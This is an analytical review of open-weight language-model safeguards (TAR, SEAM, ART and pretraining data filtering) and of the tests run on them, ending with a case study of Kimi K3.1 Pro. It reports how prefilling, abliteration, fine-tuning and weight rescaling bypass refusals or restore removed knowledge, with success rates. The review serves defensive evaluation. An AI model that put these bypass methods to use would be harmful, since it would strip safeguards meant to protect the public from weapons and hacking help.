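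They began by repeating three of TAR's own test attacks, using the developers' code and released model, with five random seeds each. A seed controls chance details such as the order of the training examples. In the original results, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was near guessing for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. In the new runs, the best of the five seeds exceeded 60% for every attack, not far below the original Llama model. The best seed matters because an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had not misreported anything.

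The attacks became more reliable when Qi, Wei and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the developers' own, or slightly changed the training schedule. They think TAR makes the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which can ruin the model before it learns anything. A schedule that prevents this instability also gets around most of the protection.

How the developers combined their results matters as well. If $H(a)$ is the harm after attack $a$, TAR's training reduces an average of $H(a)$, and its main results table reports an average too. An attacker gets

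$$\max_{a} H(a)$$

In the version of the TAR study that Qi, Wei and colleagues examined, only 2 of 28 attacks used a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Both attacks largely broke the safeguard but hardly affected the average.

The knowledge was apparently still in the model. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text, which should not have taught the model anything about weapons, largely restored its accuracy on the weapons questions. With TAR's first released model, accuracy rose even without fine-tuning. The official test presented each question without the chat template and found accuracy near 25%. When Qi, Wei and colleagues added the template and read the model's full answers, accuracy was above 45%. (The second release fixed this but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.) The prompt format alone had hidden much of the model's knowledge. Adding the chat template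 revealed the problem here, but in refusal tests the template usually hides one.

### TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a model at all, since abliteration and prefilling bypass its refusals with fewer resources.

The objectives of TAR and SEAM suggest why these attacks might work. Prefilling leaves the weights at $\theta$, so an attacker never reaches the fine-tuned weights $a(\theta)$ that TAR trains for. It also avoids the step along $g_a$ that triggers SEAM's damage. Abliteration changes the weights, but it calculates the edit directly instead of following the gradient of harmful data.

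Kuo and colleagues applied both safeguards to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three sets of harmful requests, with a judge model scoring the replies. When prefilling, they used the same generic affirmative opening for every request.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
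| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

The study's abstract says that the two attacks raise success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. It would be easy to read this as a result about prefilling, but both ends of the range come from abliteration. The 96% is SEAM on AdvBench, and the 16% is TAR on a smaller Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the table above, prefilling alone never adds more than 9 percentage points. Its highest rate, 27% for TAR on HarmBench, is slightly lower than the rate with no attack. (That starting rate of 29% also doesn't fit the "below 10%" in the abstract.)

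This study does not show that prefilling defeats TAR or SEAM, or that they resist it. The opening was too weak to test their resistance well, since it got harmful answers to only 10% to 20% of requests even from the model with no added safeguard. Struppek and colleagues found a generic opening to be among the least effective of their 23 types. Nobody seems to have tried the more effective ones on TAR or SEAM.

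Some results suggest that prefilling matters more for smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the same opening raised SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%. Adding the opening to abliteration raised the rate from 41% to 80%. TAR's rate under prefilling, however, did not rise on either of the smaller models.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiments, concludes that these defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment. The prefilling results support this only weakly. If the safeguards affected only the first few tokens of a reply, supplying those tokens should have had a large effect, but it did not on the 8-billion-parameter model. This is possibly because both methods train against whole harmful answers and not just their openings, which could raise $r$, the chance that the model still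 refuses after a compliant start. A test with stronger openings would help settle this.

### How much the abliteration results depend on extra tries

In the abliteration tests, the attacker gets many more tries, a problem that came up earlier with prefilling. Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted an attack on a request as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. For prefilling, they used a single opening. They also checked how much the result depends on this by giving the attacker fewer edits. In the table, "chosen in advance" means they picked the edit that worked best on a separate set of requests.

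| Requests | Safeguard | One random edit | One edit chosen in advance | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13% | 30% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 30% | 40% | 77% |

The middle column is probably closest to a real attack, in which someone would try several edits, keep the best and perhaps share it. By that measure, SEAM still fails badly on BeaverTails and AdvBench. On HarmBench the chosen edit happened to work poorly, but five edits chosen in advance reached 90%.

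The evidence on TAR is harder to interpret. A single chosen edit raised its rate on BeaverTails only from 5% to 6%, so most of the reported 26% came from having many tries. The rates for all 96 edits also differ between this experiment and the main results, at 68% and 62% on AdvBench and 77% and 33% on HarmBench. In another experiment with the same Llama model and BeaverTails but a different set-up, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of requests. TAR's resistance to abliteration evidently depends heavily on the details of training and testing.

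Kuo and colleagues also trained both safeguards themselves, using a different dataset from SEAM's original one. Their rehearsed attacks for TAR lasted 4 to 16 steps, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 64. The developers' own models might therefore do somewhat better or worse than these reproductions.

Still, one result fits the explanation based on the objectives very well. Abliteration removed most of SEAM's refusals, but the model did not self-destruct, since its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

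*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, supports the general point with other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. One set of attacks combined a hostile system prompt with prefilling, and another removed refusals from the model's internal activations. The study reports substantial increases in harmful answers. The first set is realistic because anyone who runs the model controls both the system prompt and the prefill, but the effect of prefilling can't be separated from that of the prompt.

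### What the safeguards cost

Kuo and colleagues' version of TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU and SEAM scored 63.0%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model. Both also refused harmless instructions more often, though still rarely, with rates rising from 0.1% to 2.4% for TAR and 2.6% for SEAM.

TAR lost 20 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a developer who wants people to use its model would hesitate to publish a version with that large a loss. The loss may also explain some of TAR's advantage over SEAM under abliteration, because a model that knows less and writes worse will give fewer answers that a judge considers harmful, even if its refusals are no sturdier. Abliteration did not reverse the loss, and TAR scored 48.4% on MMLU afterwards.

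As a partial remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It borrows TAR's idea of rehearsal but uses a different attack. At each training step, they abliterate a copy of the model, using whichever edit makes harmful answers most likely, and then adjust the original so that those answers would be less likely after the edit. Leaving out a small constant, the training minimises

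$$-\gamma_{\text{ar}}\log L(\tilde\theta;y^-)+\gamma_{\text{ret}}\,L(\theta;y^+)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the abliterated copy's weights, $y^-$ is a harmful answer, $y^+$ is an answer that the model should keep giving, and $L$ is the error in predicting an answer. The logarithm stops the first term from growing without control as the model gets worse at predicting harmful text.

The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails for Gemma 3 1B, before and after adding ART.

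| Safeguard | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

ART recovered a useful share of the lost protection, but abliteration still succeeded on about half of the requests or more. ART also reduced the success of the generic prefill, even though training didn't include one. Refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11% on the model with no other safeguard, but fell from 13.5% to 5% on the TAR model.

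On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ART alone reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. Adding ART to TAR gave success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning, so the combined model still failed on a large share of requests under both attacks. Each kind of rehearsal seems to help mostly against the attack rehearsed, so a developer would have to add a new rehearsal for every attack it could think of.

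### Inconsistent tests of tamper resistance

Such claims keep failing partly because developers choose their own tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared how the developers of four defences, including TAR, had evaluated them. It found that no more than one of the four groups had used each of three common safety measures. It also cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

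TamperBench applies the same nine attacks to every model and runs 40 trials to find the best settings for each pairing of model and attack. It measures harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. An attack counts only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that condition, a tester could report a high harm score for a model that the attack had made useless.

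At least one attack raised the score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. TAR's released refusal model lowered the worst score for Llama-3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, one of the few visible benefits among the defences. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of that gap came from failing to follow the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Together with the results of Kuo and colleagues, this makes it fairly certain that the loss of capability comes from TAR itself rather than from a quirk of one test.

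TamperBench included SDD, which like SEAM aims to make a model degrade during harmful training, but it did not include SEAM itself. On two of the three models tested, SDD's average harm score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. This is a reason to be cautious about SEAM's own results until outsiders have tested it with a similar search.

A second benchmark shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow a model throughout a fine-tuning attack and calculate

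$$\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

where $S(t)$ is safety and $C(t)$ is general capability after $t$ steps. This gives credit to a safeguard that lasts longer before it fails, which a single measurement at the end would miss. TAR's knowledge-restricting approach came last of 11 models because its capability was so low, although its safety was high. (The study gives its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but it comes last either way.)

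This measure penalises a loss of capability during an attack, which is what SEAM is designed to cause. TamperBench, by contrast, doesn't count an attack as a success if it wrecks the model. The two benchmarks could therefore rank the same self-destructive model very differently. TamperBench's rule seems better suited to judging misuse, because an attacker gains little from a broken model. Testers should report capability before the attack separately, because it matters to everyone else.

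Neither benchmark tests prefilling. TamperBench's attacks change the model's weights or internal activations, and TamperTest's attacks all use fine-tuning.

### What "tamper-resistant" can claim

The omission follows from the usual definition of tampering. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) defines tampering as changes to a model's weights or internal activations and treats input attacks as a separate category. Prefilling therefore isn't tampering, and a model could pass every tampering test yet still answer harmful requests once someone has written the start of its reply. Researchers may find the distinction useful, but people deciding whether to publish weights are likely to think "tamper-resistant" means resistant to misuse in general.

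An attacker is free to choose the easiest method. If $c$ is the effort that each method takes, the protection a safeguard gives against someone who only wants to get past refusals is roughly

$$\min(c_{\text{prefilling}},\;c_{\text{abliteration}},\;c_{\text{fine-tuning}})$$

Making fine-tuning a hundred times harder does not increase the effort needed for the easiest attack if abliteration is still easy, as the evidence suggests it is for SEAM. The effort needed to break either TAR or SEAM by prefilling remains unknown, because testing one weak opening provides little evidence of how hard it would be for a determined user.

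Resistance to fine-tuning can still be useful even if a model's refusals are easy to bypass, because an attacker who wants to teach the model a new dangerous skill has to train it. It could also keep people who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons from removing its refusals by accident. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that progress on such limited goals is valuable as long as developers state them clearly. TamperBench has some encouraging results of this kind. A tuned version of the Booster defence cut the harm score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 in a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, but it made little difference against the full attack.

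Qi, Wei and colleagues compare claims about a model's safeguards to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, and buyers can decide whether that is enough. Testers could be just as specific about a model by reporting which attacks they used, how many steps and random seeds they allowed, the worst result, and how much general ability the model lost because of the safeguard.

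In the original evaluation on Llama-3 8B, TAR's refusal version reduced the average success rate of five fine-tuning attacks from 72.5% to 63.9%, with a clear loss in conversational ability. The evaluation did not test prefilling or abliteration. "Resistant to some fine-tuning" would be a fair short label. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning has no basis for calling a safeguard "tamper-resistant", at least if readers will take the term to cover everything that someone with the weights can do.

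Kuo and colleagues think that robust protection will require removing harmful knowledge, because knowledge that is only hidden is still there for an attacker to recover. The knowledge version of TAR was meant to remove it after training but apparently failed. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it at all.

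## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous knowledge before training

A prefilled opening can make a model continue an answer that it would otherwise refuse, but it can't supply facts that the model never learned. The chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer is

$$P(\text{useful}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers})$$

Refusal training reduces how often a model answers harmful requests, and prefilling raises it again. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, which reduces how often the model's answers are right. Suppose a refusal-trained model answers 2% of harmful requests and gets 90% of those answers right, while a filtered model answers all of them and gets 5% right. A chat-template evaluation that counts any answer as a success would give them attack success rates of 2% and 100%. If prefilling makes both models answer every request,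 the refusal-trained model gives useful answers 90% of the time and the filtered model still only 5%.

The main test of this idea comes from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

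### Filtering 400 million documents

The filter had to use little compute per document, because the main training set contained about 410 million documents. The researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology. Software then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. In a test that included ordinary web pages, this method flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

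The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked each flagged document and let many through. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biosecurity questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers also used. The questions are harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Many are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they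 showed the model each option separately and checked which one it rated most likely.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biosecurity, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both biosecurity tests. The strong filter brought the model down to that level on the test where it could not compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, the two filters removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General ability hardly changed, and most of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from a single reading test.

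The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a modestly capable model. It is weaker evidence that filtering would work for a model that learns far more from the rest of its training data.

### Attacks through the prompt

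O'Brien and colleagues did not test prefilling. Their models had no chat training, so they had no assistant turn to prefill and no trained refusals to get past. The researchers tried two other attacks that change only the input. One put 16 other questions with their answers before each question, and the other used a computer search to find text that drew out correct answers.

The filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered one under both attacks. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Filtering worked better against the computer search, while circuit breaking worked better against the worked examples. Combining them generally gave the best protection.

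Prefilling a short affirmative opening would probably achieve little against the filtered models, since it contains even less information than 16 worked examples. This is an inference, which researchers could test directly by giving a filtered model chat training, prefilling its replies and marking the answers for accuracy.

Filtering does much less to prevent harmful behaviour that takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. They found it only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and more vulnerable to worked examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A publisher still has to rely on refusals to stop a model from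 writing threats or scam messages.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical text, which served as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. A model trained without the individual medical words and phrases refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

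### Putting the knowledge back

In the hardest test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the kind of papers they had removed from the training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged, so fine-tuning for harmless purposes is unlikely to restore the knowledge.

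The attack on the filtered models processed about 2.5 times as many examples as either the longest attack by Tamirisa and colleagues (on TAR) or the longest by Qi, Wei and colleagues. Comparing the number of steps overstates the difference, because those earlier attacks had 500 and 1,000 steps, respectively, but used more examples in each step.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is not much of an obstacle but argue that data is harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, because it includes tests an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from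 PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to collect, but nobody has measured how much harder.

Filtering still changes who can misuse a model, because an attacker has to find texts containing the missing information and train the model on them, or supply the information in the prompt. Prefilling the start of a response or downloading an abliterated copy is no longer enough.

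A University of Oxford announcement quotes Casper making a stronger claim, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Later experiments make this claim hard to defend.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins. These models learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text. Retraining on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The researchers compared the results with unfiltered models of the same size, which the earlier tests on Evo 2 lacked. But protein sequences are easy to download, so this is close to the worst case for filtering.

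Two studies that removed medical text also found less protection than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after training. Undoing the filtering of individual words and phrases took 13 times as much data as undoing RMU.

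Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on roughly 20 billion tokens with the most medical documents removed. About 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough for it to match an unfiltered model. They then tried suppressing the subject during training by following every 50 ordinary steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the requirement to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many, with little loss of general ability.

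These token counts aren't comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Both medical studies measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which a model can quickly get better at by learning their vocabulary and style. Answering difficult questions about dangerous biology probably takes more data. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is very little text, so the improvement is more interesting as a research direction than as a safeguard.

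### A challenge using the same models

The most direct criticism comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that what a model knows at release cannot by itself guarantee that it will be slow to learn more. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, $a$, that should learn to output its input $x$, which is either 1 or −1. It computes $ax$ and starts with $a=0$, so its output reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is

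$$L(a)=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At $a=0$ the model has none of the knowledge, but the slope there is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves the weight to $a=1$, where the error is zero.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. Some weights in a language model come in pairs whose effects multiply, so scaling one set up and the other down can leave every output unchanged while changing how quickly the model learns. They trained the models for 293 steps on biosecurity questions from WMDP and tested them on questions held back from training.

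| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of it on the others. It also made the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous text, look about as tamper-resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights are scaled.

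That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The attack was short, used one simple training method and trained on test questions instead of papers. A gap of 6 points remained on the held-back questions, though with three runs per model it could be chance. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this amount of training, and accept that filtering can be useful. But their theoretical point holds, because an attacker can rescale the weights with almost no effort before training. A publisher therefore can't treat the number of steps one attack needed as a guaranteed minimum.

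### Whether filtering works better on larger models

Three follow-up studies found that the effect of filtering grows with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models.

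In the protein experiments, both filtered and unfiltered models became more accurate at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew larger. The filtered models gained about 36% as much, so the gap widened even though they improved. For misuse, a model's absolute capability matters more than the gap, and a large enough filtered model could pass a danger threshold that a small unfiltered one does not reach.

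None of these follow-ups used a language model larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. Cost is one likely reason. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments of this kind as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

OpenAI halved the amount of some biology data for gpt-oss, a much larger model, with no visible effect. But a filter that leaves half of the material may be too weak, since a large model can learn a fact from a few documents. Several other developers mention filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

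### Knowledge from outside the model

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the models and then giving them the abstract defeated every defence the researchers tried, including combinations of defences.

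Deep Ignorance points out that an attacker who can search for the information could also read it without the model's help. This argument is fair when the answer is in a single abstract, but weaker when the model can find and combine many papers, or explain them to someone who would not understand them alone. That help depends on general scientific ability, which the filter is designed to leave intact.

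The same limit applies to prefilling. A prefill that contains the key facts supplies them much as a document would, and a filtered model may be able to build on them.

### Cybersecurity is harder to cut out

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts in a recognisable set of documents. It is less suited to hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of its 430 tasks into explaining a software flaw, showing that the flaw is real (for example by making the program crash) and turning it into a working attack. Defenders need the explanation and often the demonstration, which together are most of the work of building an attack. A filter strict enough to remove this material from the training data would also make the model worse at fixing software.

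*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of 113 systems built for security work had abilities that were offensive or useful to both attackers and defenders. It attributes much of this ability to the software around the model, which data filtering doesn't change.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, and their models became worse at predicting cybersecurity papers. But the remaining training data included a lot of code, and a model could learn a lot about finding flaws from it. Moonshot AI has since tried filtering cybersecurity data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

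### Scoring a filtered model

An attack success rate that counts willing answers can be badly wrong for a filtered model, which may answer willingly but incorrectly. Rathi and Radford asked their chat-trained models common health questions and had a judge model score the answers separately for relevance, coherence and correctness. Removing medical words and phrases from the training data cut correctness by a factor of at least 10, and relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four. The filtered model still tried to answer, but some replies were repetitive nonsense and others were fluent but false, such as a warning that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease.

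Tests by Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues showed that many judges would count a fluent false answer as a success. For their jailbreak experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used a judge that scored refusal, correctness and specificity separately. Separate scoring is better, but the judge must have enough knowledge of the subject to spot a mistake.

Questions with known answers avoid that problem, provided the tester removes those that a model can guess. They measure recall more than the ability to help with practical work, so a low score doesn't show how useful the model would be to an attacker. Testers also need to compare the score with that of an unfiltered model of the same size and training, because a filtered model may do badly only through general weakness. Few publishers will train a second full-sized model for this, but a smaller pair, one filtered and one unfiltered, would give some indication.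 Testers should also repeat the questions with search tools and relevant papers available, since anyone who runs the model can provide both.

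## Kimi K3.1 Pro: near-perfect refusal and what outside testers found

In October 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing cybersecurity data from its training. The model refused nearly every openly harmful request. Five days after Moonshot published the weights, the research organisation FAR.AI reported that one short prefill, reused without changes, got past almost all of those refusals.

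### A hosted launch, then the weights

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. On 23 October, Moonshot opened it to users of its apps and API and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It met that date, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. (Some accounts give 24 October and 5 November, probably because of the time difference with Beijing.)

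Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described only an intention during those 12 days. Outsiders could send prompts to the hosted model but could not fine-tune it or edit its weights.

Few people can run K3.1 Pro at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Someone who wants to prefill it will probably have to rent servers or find a host that allows prefilling.

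Metro Libre reports that Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could in principle use those agreements to make large hosts block prefilling. Smaller hosts and people who rent servers for private use don't need an agreement.

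### What Moonshot disclosed about hacking

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as later training continued. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then measured the effect with an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. For each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the data removal solved 90.5%.

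The table adds other scores that Moonshot published, as reported by ITHome, and the K3 score from Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are also hacking benchmarks.

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, data not removed | 90.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
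| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

After rounding, every score on the internal test matches a whole number of twenty-firsts (7, 19, 17, 12 and 18, from top to bottom), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, which could easily be chance. There would then be very little evidence for Moonshot's conclusion, reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that the filtering worked.

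Even at face value, the effect of filtering is small compared with the improvement since K3. The score rose by 48 points and would have risen by about 57 without the data removal, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so filtering the later training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. In this respect, the release is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were never trained on the filtered documents.

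Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not claim that the released model is bad at hacking. It also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

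The argument for defenders is reasonable, but the comparison with closed models is a poor safety limit because it allows open models to become more capable whenever closed ones do. It also leaves out that a company hosting a closed model can filter requests and ban accounts. Being behind the frontier is little assurance of safety when OpenAI rates its own Astra model above High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's threshold for gpt-oss at least did not depend on what competitors had released.

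Maier, who gives the most detailed account of Moonshot's cybersecurity section, mentions no test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing skill. There isn't much to restore on the internal test, since the unfiltered version scored only 9.5 points higher. It would be more useful to train the released model specifically for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how far past 90.5% it could get on harder tasks.

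Outside pressure may have influenced how Moonshot presented the filtering. About a week before the launch, the Chinese government published draft export controls on some AI hacking tools. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) describes similar cuts by Tencent and Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship model. But the published draft is unlikely to explain the filtering itself, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the draft came out.

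### One prefill for every request

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published by FAR.AI on 9 November, reports how the model responded to requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of requests sent directly. When the testers began its reply with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every threat domain they tested.

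"Up to" means that 99.4% is the highest rate FAR.AI found, not an average. It is hard to attribute that rate to many tries, because one text produced nearly all the successes. FAR.AI may have tried several texts before choosing this one, which would inflate the rate slightly, but a lucky choice can't produce a rate near 100% over a whole set of requests.

Reusing one text also makes the attack take less work. Vega and colleagues generated a new opening for each request. With K3.1 Pro, only one person has to find an effective text, and others can copy it without understanding why it works.

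The weakness was also foreseeable, because Struppek and colleagues had already found it in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi-K2-Thinking. K3.1 Pro complied with a smaller share of plain requests than that model did. Moonshot's models therefore seem to have become better at refusing plain requests, although the two tests used different requests and numbers of tries. There is no sign of a similar improvement under prefilling.

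### Why the gap is widest for the model that looks safest

With $q$ as the chance that a model begins by complying and $r$ as the chance that it still refuses after a compliant opening, the gap between the two tests is

$$(1-r) - q(1-r) = (1-r)(1-q)$$

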